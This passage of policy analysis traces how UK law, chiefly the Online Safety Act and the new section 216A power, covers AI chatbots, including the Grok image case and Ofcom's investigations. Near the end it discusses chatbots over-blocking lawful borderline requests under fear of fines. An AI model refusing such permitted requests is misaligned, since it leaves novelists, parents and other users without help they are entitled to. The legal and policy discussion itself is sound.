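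This partly supports Burrows's complaint. Bunting was frank about the uncertainty, and a regulator cannot fill a gap that Parliament left in a statute. But he did not say whether Ofcom thought a social network's own chatbot triggered the illegal content duties, which he could have done.

The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, then asked Bunting to confirm that large language models such as ChatGPT were not in any category of system that the Act regulates. He said that was correct, though the Act would cover their output if somebody shared it. When she said this seemed to be a large gap, he agreed. His answer excluded more systems than Ofcom's letter did, because under the letter a standalone chatbot with live web search is a search service.

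The technology minister Baroness Jones of Whitchurch gave evidence later the same morning. She told the committee, "We think the Online Safety Act does cover generative AI", because the Act was technology-neutral. Asked how, she talked about identifying posts wherever they came from. Onwurah objected that this dealt with content, not services like ChatGPT, and the minister replied that a service would have to qualify under the Act. Her official, Talitha Rowland, went through the situations in Ofcom's letter and conceded that the coverage was "not totally comprehensive".

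By that point, the two sides disagreed less about the law than about how to describe it. Both accepted that the Act covered AI-generated posts and that some chatbots were outside it. But the minister began by telling MPs that the Act covered generative AI, while Bunting agreed that there was a large gap. Ministers had caused the same confusion in 2023 by calling a technology "in scope" when only some uses of it were.

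The committee concluded in July that the Act was "already out of date" because it did not deal adequately with generative AI, as Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) reports. It wanted the government to regulate generative AI products and close loopholes in the Act, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Inquiry finds UK Government must regulate GenAI and close online safety loopholes*. The government and Ofcom resisted new obligations for generative AI, arguing that existing powers and frameworks were enough. MLex's *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms* (2025) summarised their responses on 17 October.

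That position did not last long. On 11 November, Figueiredo (2025) reported that Bunting had described Ofcom's approach to chatbots as "case by case", with products such as ChatGPT in a grey area. A case-by-case approach may be the only practical way to apply definitions that depend on a product's features, especially as companies keep changing those features. But it is little use to a parent who wants to know whether the law protects a child on a particular app, or to a company that has to decide whether to carry out a risk assessment.

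Onwurah complained in the Commons the next day that her committee had heard "conflicting evidence from Ministers and Ofcom". In the exchange, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2025), she asked when the Act covered advice from a chatbot and whether it would be enforced. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, answered that the Act covered chatbots involving live search and user-to-user engagement. But Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*, another record of the session, shows that the Secretary of State had commissioned work on gaps in the Act's coverage.

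Hersey (2025) reported on 10 December that Narayan had asked MPs to point out any gaps they saw in the Act's treatment of chatbots. A week later, CMS's *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025) reported that the government was considering tougher regulation. The Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, had told MPs that she was "especially worried" about young people forming unhealthy relationships with generative AI tools. Ofcom published its explainer the following day, which said that any change to its powers was a matter for the government and Parliament.

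## The Grok case and the power to extend the Act, 2026

At the start of 2026, people were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. xAI created Grok as a general-purpose assistant, but the social network X had also embedded a version of it. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that this brought Grok's image-making to a much wider audience.

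The Act treats the Grok account on X differently from the standalone Grok service, even though both could make the same image. Other users can encounter an image that the Grok account posts in a thread on X, while one made privately in the standalone service may reach only the person who asked for it. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally in scope only if they are pornographic or if users of the chatbot can share them with one another. It therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok. Rei-Anderson wrote for CREATe that it took more than a superficial understanding of the Act to see why Ofcom would pursue X and not xAI.

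On 6 February it became an offence to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. Someone who typed such a request into standalone Grok could be committing a crime, but xAI had no duty under the Online Safety Act to stop Grok from carrying it out. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. Those checks would keep children from seeing the images but would not protect the people shown in them.

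### The investigations of X and Novi

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the investigation originally covered whether X had properly assessed the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and whether it had done enough to reduce them. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* reports that Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and its built-in Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* records that X had by then introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people, but Ofcom continued its investigation.

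On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had discovered that accounts without a verified adult age could reach pornography that X had put behind an age gate, though only under specific conditions. The problem had no direct connection with the reports about Grok, and X fixed it at once. Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case without making findings. The rest of the investigation was still open at the beginning of December, and Ofcom had said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

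Lawyers disagree about whether a social network is responsible for what its own chatbot produces. A decision could help settle the question, but Ofcom may be able to avoid answering it, because X must also manage the risk that people will use its service to commit priority offences, the crimes that carry the strictest duties under the Act.

Ofcom opened the second investigation on 15 January, into Novi Ltd and its site Joi.com, where people talk to AI companion characters. In its announcement, Ofcom (2026) put the site's audience in late 2025 at nearly 6.5 million users a month, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) names two possible breaches. Novi may have lacked highly effective age checks for pornography, and it may not have kept a written assessment of whether children could access the site. The first falls under section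 12, which suggests that Ofcom regards Joi.com as a user-to-user service rather than just a publisher of its own pornography. The investigation, which was still open in June 2026, does not cover what the companions tell people about subjects other than sex.

### The power in the Crime and Policing Act

On 16 February the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, announced that the government would close the gap with an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) described the amendment as requiring chatbot providers to protect users from illegal content. The UK government's notes more exactly described it as an amendment that would "allow the government to require" this.

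The Bill became law on 29 April. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a new section 216A to the Online Safety Act, under which the Secretary of State may by regulations "amend any provision of this Act" to reduce the risks of harm to people in the UK from either of two things:

- "illegal AI-generated content";
- "the use of AI services for the commission or facilitation of priority offences".

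An AI service is any internet service that can generate AI content, regardless of how much of its content is AI-generated. It doesn't matter whether another user could see the output or whether the chatbot searched the web. The section also removes the obstacle that lawyers had found in section 59(14), which limits illegal content on a user-to-user service to what users generate. Ministers are to disregard that restriction when defining illegal AI-generated content.

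The regulations could put AI services under the existing duties to assess and reduce illegal content, or under similar duties written for them. They could make companies report child sexual abuse material and act on fraudulent advertisements. They could give Ofcom its usual powers to demand information and impose fines. Ministers can rewrite the Act's references to bots and automated tools and exempt particular kinds of AI service, but they cannot alter section 234, which defines harm.

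Section 216A has been in force since 29 April, but it places no duty on any company. A standalone chatbot that was outside the Act when the Grok images appeared will stay outside it until ministers make regulations and those regulations take effect. Parliament set no deadline for making them, though section 249 requires a progress report by 31 December 2026 unless draft regulations come first.

Other parts of the Act deal with AI companies more directly. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes an offence of making, adapting or supplying a "nudification" tool, which generates purported intimate images of a person. The law firm Osborne Clarke adds that a corresponding offence covers generators of child sexual abuse material, and that both offences apply to companies as well as individuals. Because supplying the tool is itself an offence, a prosecutor would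 not have to show that anyone shared an image.

### Illegal content and lawful harm

The new power covers only illegal content and criminal use. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* calls this a serious gap because a chatbot can produce dangerous material that breaks no law, such as material that encourages self-harm or suicide. The government, however, lists content that encourages suicide among the illegal material it wants to stop. Both can be right, because encouraging suicide is a crime only if someone intends it, and intent is hard to establish when a chatbot writes the words.

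The Act treats advice to a thirteen-year-old on how to stop eating as content harmful to children, but giving that advice is not usually a crime. Even if ministers used all their powers under section 216A, the provider of a standalone chatbot would probably have no new duty to withhold it from the girl in the example.

Section 70 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which also became law at the end of April, gives ministers a separate power by inserting section 214A into the Online Safety Act. According to Winston Taylor, ministers can use it to protect children from a risk of harm, including harm from content, by making specified services prevent or restrict children's access. The restriction can apply to a whole service or to some of its features. Stephenson Harwood gives time limits and curfews as examples, and adds that ministers can now change the age, currently 13, at which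 children can consent to the use of their data.

This power does not require the content to be illegal, so it could cover the girl's conversation. But it works mainly by controlling access. A minister could bar thirteen-year-olds from a chatbot or have its companion features switched off for them, but that would not make the company responsible for the safety of the chatbot's answers. A child who got past the age check would get the same advice as before.

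The government consulted on such measures from March to 26 May. DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026) confirms that the consultation covered possible age restrictions on both AI chatbots and social media. Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, reports that it drew over 116,000 responses and that the main result, published in August, was a ban on social media for under-16s from spring 2027. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that a larger share of children than of adults use chatbots, and that both groups use them for companionship.

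### The consultation of December 2026

On 8 December, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a consultation on how to use section 216A. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that two chatbots posing a similar risk can come under different rules because of how they work. The department asks which services the regulations should cover and what they should require of those services. Besides chatbots, the regulations could cover image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf.

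Under the proposals, a company in scope would have to assess the risk that its service produces illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. Ofcom could investigate and impose fines up to the Act's existing maximum. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government intends to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. Ministers must therefore still give Parliament the progress report due on 31 December.

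The department also announced a taskforce on labelling AI content. Illingworth had complained a month earlier that labelling was young people's most consistent request in the children's consultation, and that the government's response never mentioned it.

If regulations are made in 2027, enforcement may not begin that year. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that the regulator had spent a year and a half writing codes of practice because it could not measure a company's conduct or take enforcement action without them (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). If chatbots need their own codes, enforcement could again have to wait until Ofcom has written them.

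### Woods's evidence to the Lords

Woods discussed the Act as a whole when she appeared before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November. The chair, Baroness Keeley, cited an Ofcom report that had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began, and asked whether the framework needed fundamental reform.

Woods thought it did not. She said that services are not neutral about content and behaviour, and that it is legitimate to make companies responsible for the design of their services because they control it. She added that an approach based on principles helps keep the law from going out of date. Starting again would also give companies a reason to stop complying with the present rules, just as enforcement was beginning.

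She criticised how Ofcom had applied the Act. She had made assumptions, "which perhaps proved unfounded", about how far Ofcom would go without an explicit instruction in the legislation. The codes concentrate on takedown systems and highly effective age verification, both of which the Act specifically requires. "Maybe the regulator was at sea," she said, according to the uncorrected transcript. Sir Jeremy Wright, who was Culture Secretary when the government published its 2019 White Paper, went further and said the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. He credited Woods and Perrin with persuading him to choose a duty of care over a list of dos and don'ts, which he thought would be out of date almost as soon as it was written.

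If Woods is right about Ofcom, the wording of the chatbot regulations will matter a great deal. A general instruction to reduce illegal content might produce codes about reporting buttons and takedown times, which are of little use to someone reading a chatbot's reply alone. Ministers who want Ofcom to examine how companies train and test their models would be wise to say so in the regulations.

### Objections to extending the Act

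Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, offers an objection to that advice. He said after the February announcement that bringing chatbots into the Act would probably require tailored rules and so complicate legislation that was already too prescriptive. Section 216A makes this likely because it allows different rules for different kinds of AI service and for different tools on the same service. But the present law is already complicated for chatbot companies, whose duties can change when they add web search or a group chat. A single definition of an AI service would at least remove that uncertainty.

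A more practical difficulty is that Parliament wrote many of the duties for posts, and takedown duties do little for a private conversation. Other duties carry over better, because a company can assess what its model is likely to produce, train it to refuse certain requests and block some outputs before they appear. Section 216A expressly allows duties on the "design, operation or use" of AI services, so ministers need not copy the takedown rules.

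Ministers will find it harder to deal with the problem of intent that Taylor Wessing raised. They can amend section 59(12), the rule on content generated by bots, to specify whose state of mind counts or whether to presume intent. Without such a provision, the new duties might work well for abuse images, which are illegal to possess however they were made, but poorly for conversations about suicide.

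Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that legislators are applying to chatbots measures that did not work on social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose was writing about nearly 100 state bills for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. This argument is stronger against the access restrictions in the schools legislation than against section 216A, because a duty to assess and prevent illegal output is already fairly close to a targeted safeguard.

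Others worry about freedom of expression. In *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*, Irandoost and Parry told the same Lords inquiry that BBC Verify had found lawful material restricted after the children's duties began. X had restricted footage of a parliamentary speech that anyone could watch on Parliament's website, and a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for his family, although it showed no bodies. X lifted the restriction on the Gaza video after the BBC contacted it.

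Those restrictions came from rules on lawful content, which section 216A does not extend. But a company facing a large fine has a similar incentive to refuse borderline requests about crime, drugs or self-harm, including those from a novelist or a worried parent. Over-blocking would be harder to detect on a chatbot, because there is no missing post for a journalist to find. The Act requires services to consider freedom of expression and privacy when they choose safety measures. Section 216A allows ministers to apply that duty to AI services but does not require them to.

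Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms* reported fears that the power would give ministers too much authority and weaken democratic scrutiny. As the government first tabled it, the companion proposal for children would have let ministers change any legislation on the subject (Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*). Baroness Kidron told the Lords on 18 March that taking a power, holding another consultation and making regulations without parliamentary oversight "is not action; it is kicking the problem down the road" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)).

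Kidron overstated the lack of oversight, since both Houses must approve regulations under section 216A, though they cannot amend them. The government argued that it needed to act quickly as AI changed. That argument looks weaker now, because more than seven months passed between the Act becoming law and the consultation starting.

Kidron wanted a criminal offence instead. In March, MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026) carried a statement by 31 organisations and individuals who backed her amendment and said the government's approach failed to address systemic harms beyond illegal content. The Lords voted on 18 March to criminalise the development or supply of chatbots that produce certain content. In *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, RPC expected the government to resist in the Commons because it preferred to extend the Online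 Safety Act. The offences for nudification tools and abuse-image generators are much narrower than the campaigners wanted. However, a regulator can require a company to improve a product before anyone is hurt, without having to prove a crime.

In November 2026 MPs and peers called for safety testing before release. The illegal content duties would meet part of this demand, because a service must carry out a new risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its design. But the Act gives a new service three months to complete its first assessment, so a company could launch a chatbot before finishing the work. A written assessment also differs from a test of what the model does. A testing requirement would be closer to the supplier's duty that Carnegie UK recommended in 2023, and it could cover advice that is lawful but dangerous to a child. Ministers could probably use the section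 216A regulations to require some testing for illegal output, but testing for lawful harms, such as advice on starvation, would need another legal basis.
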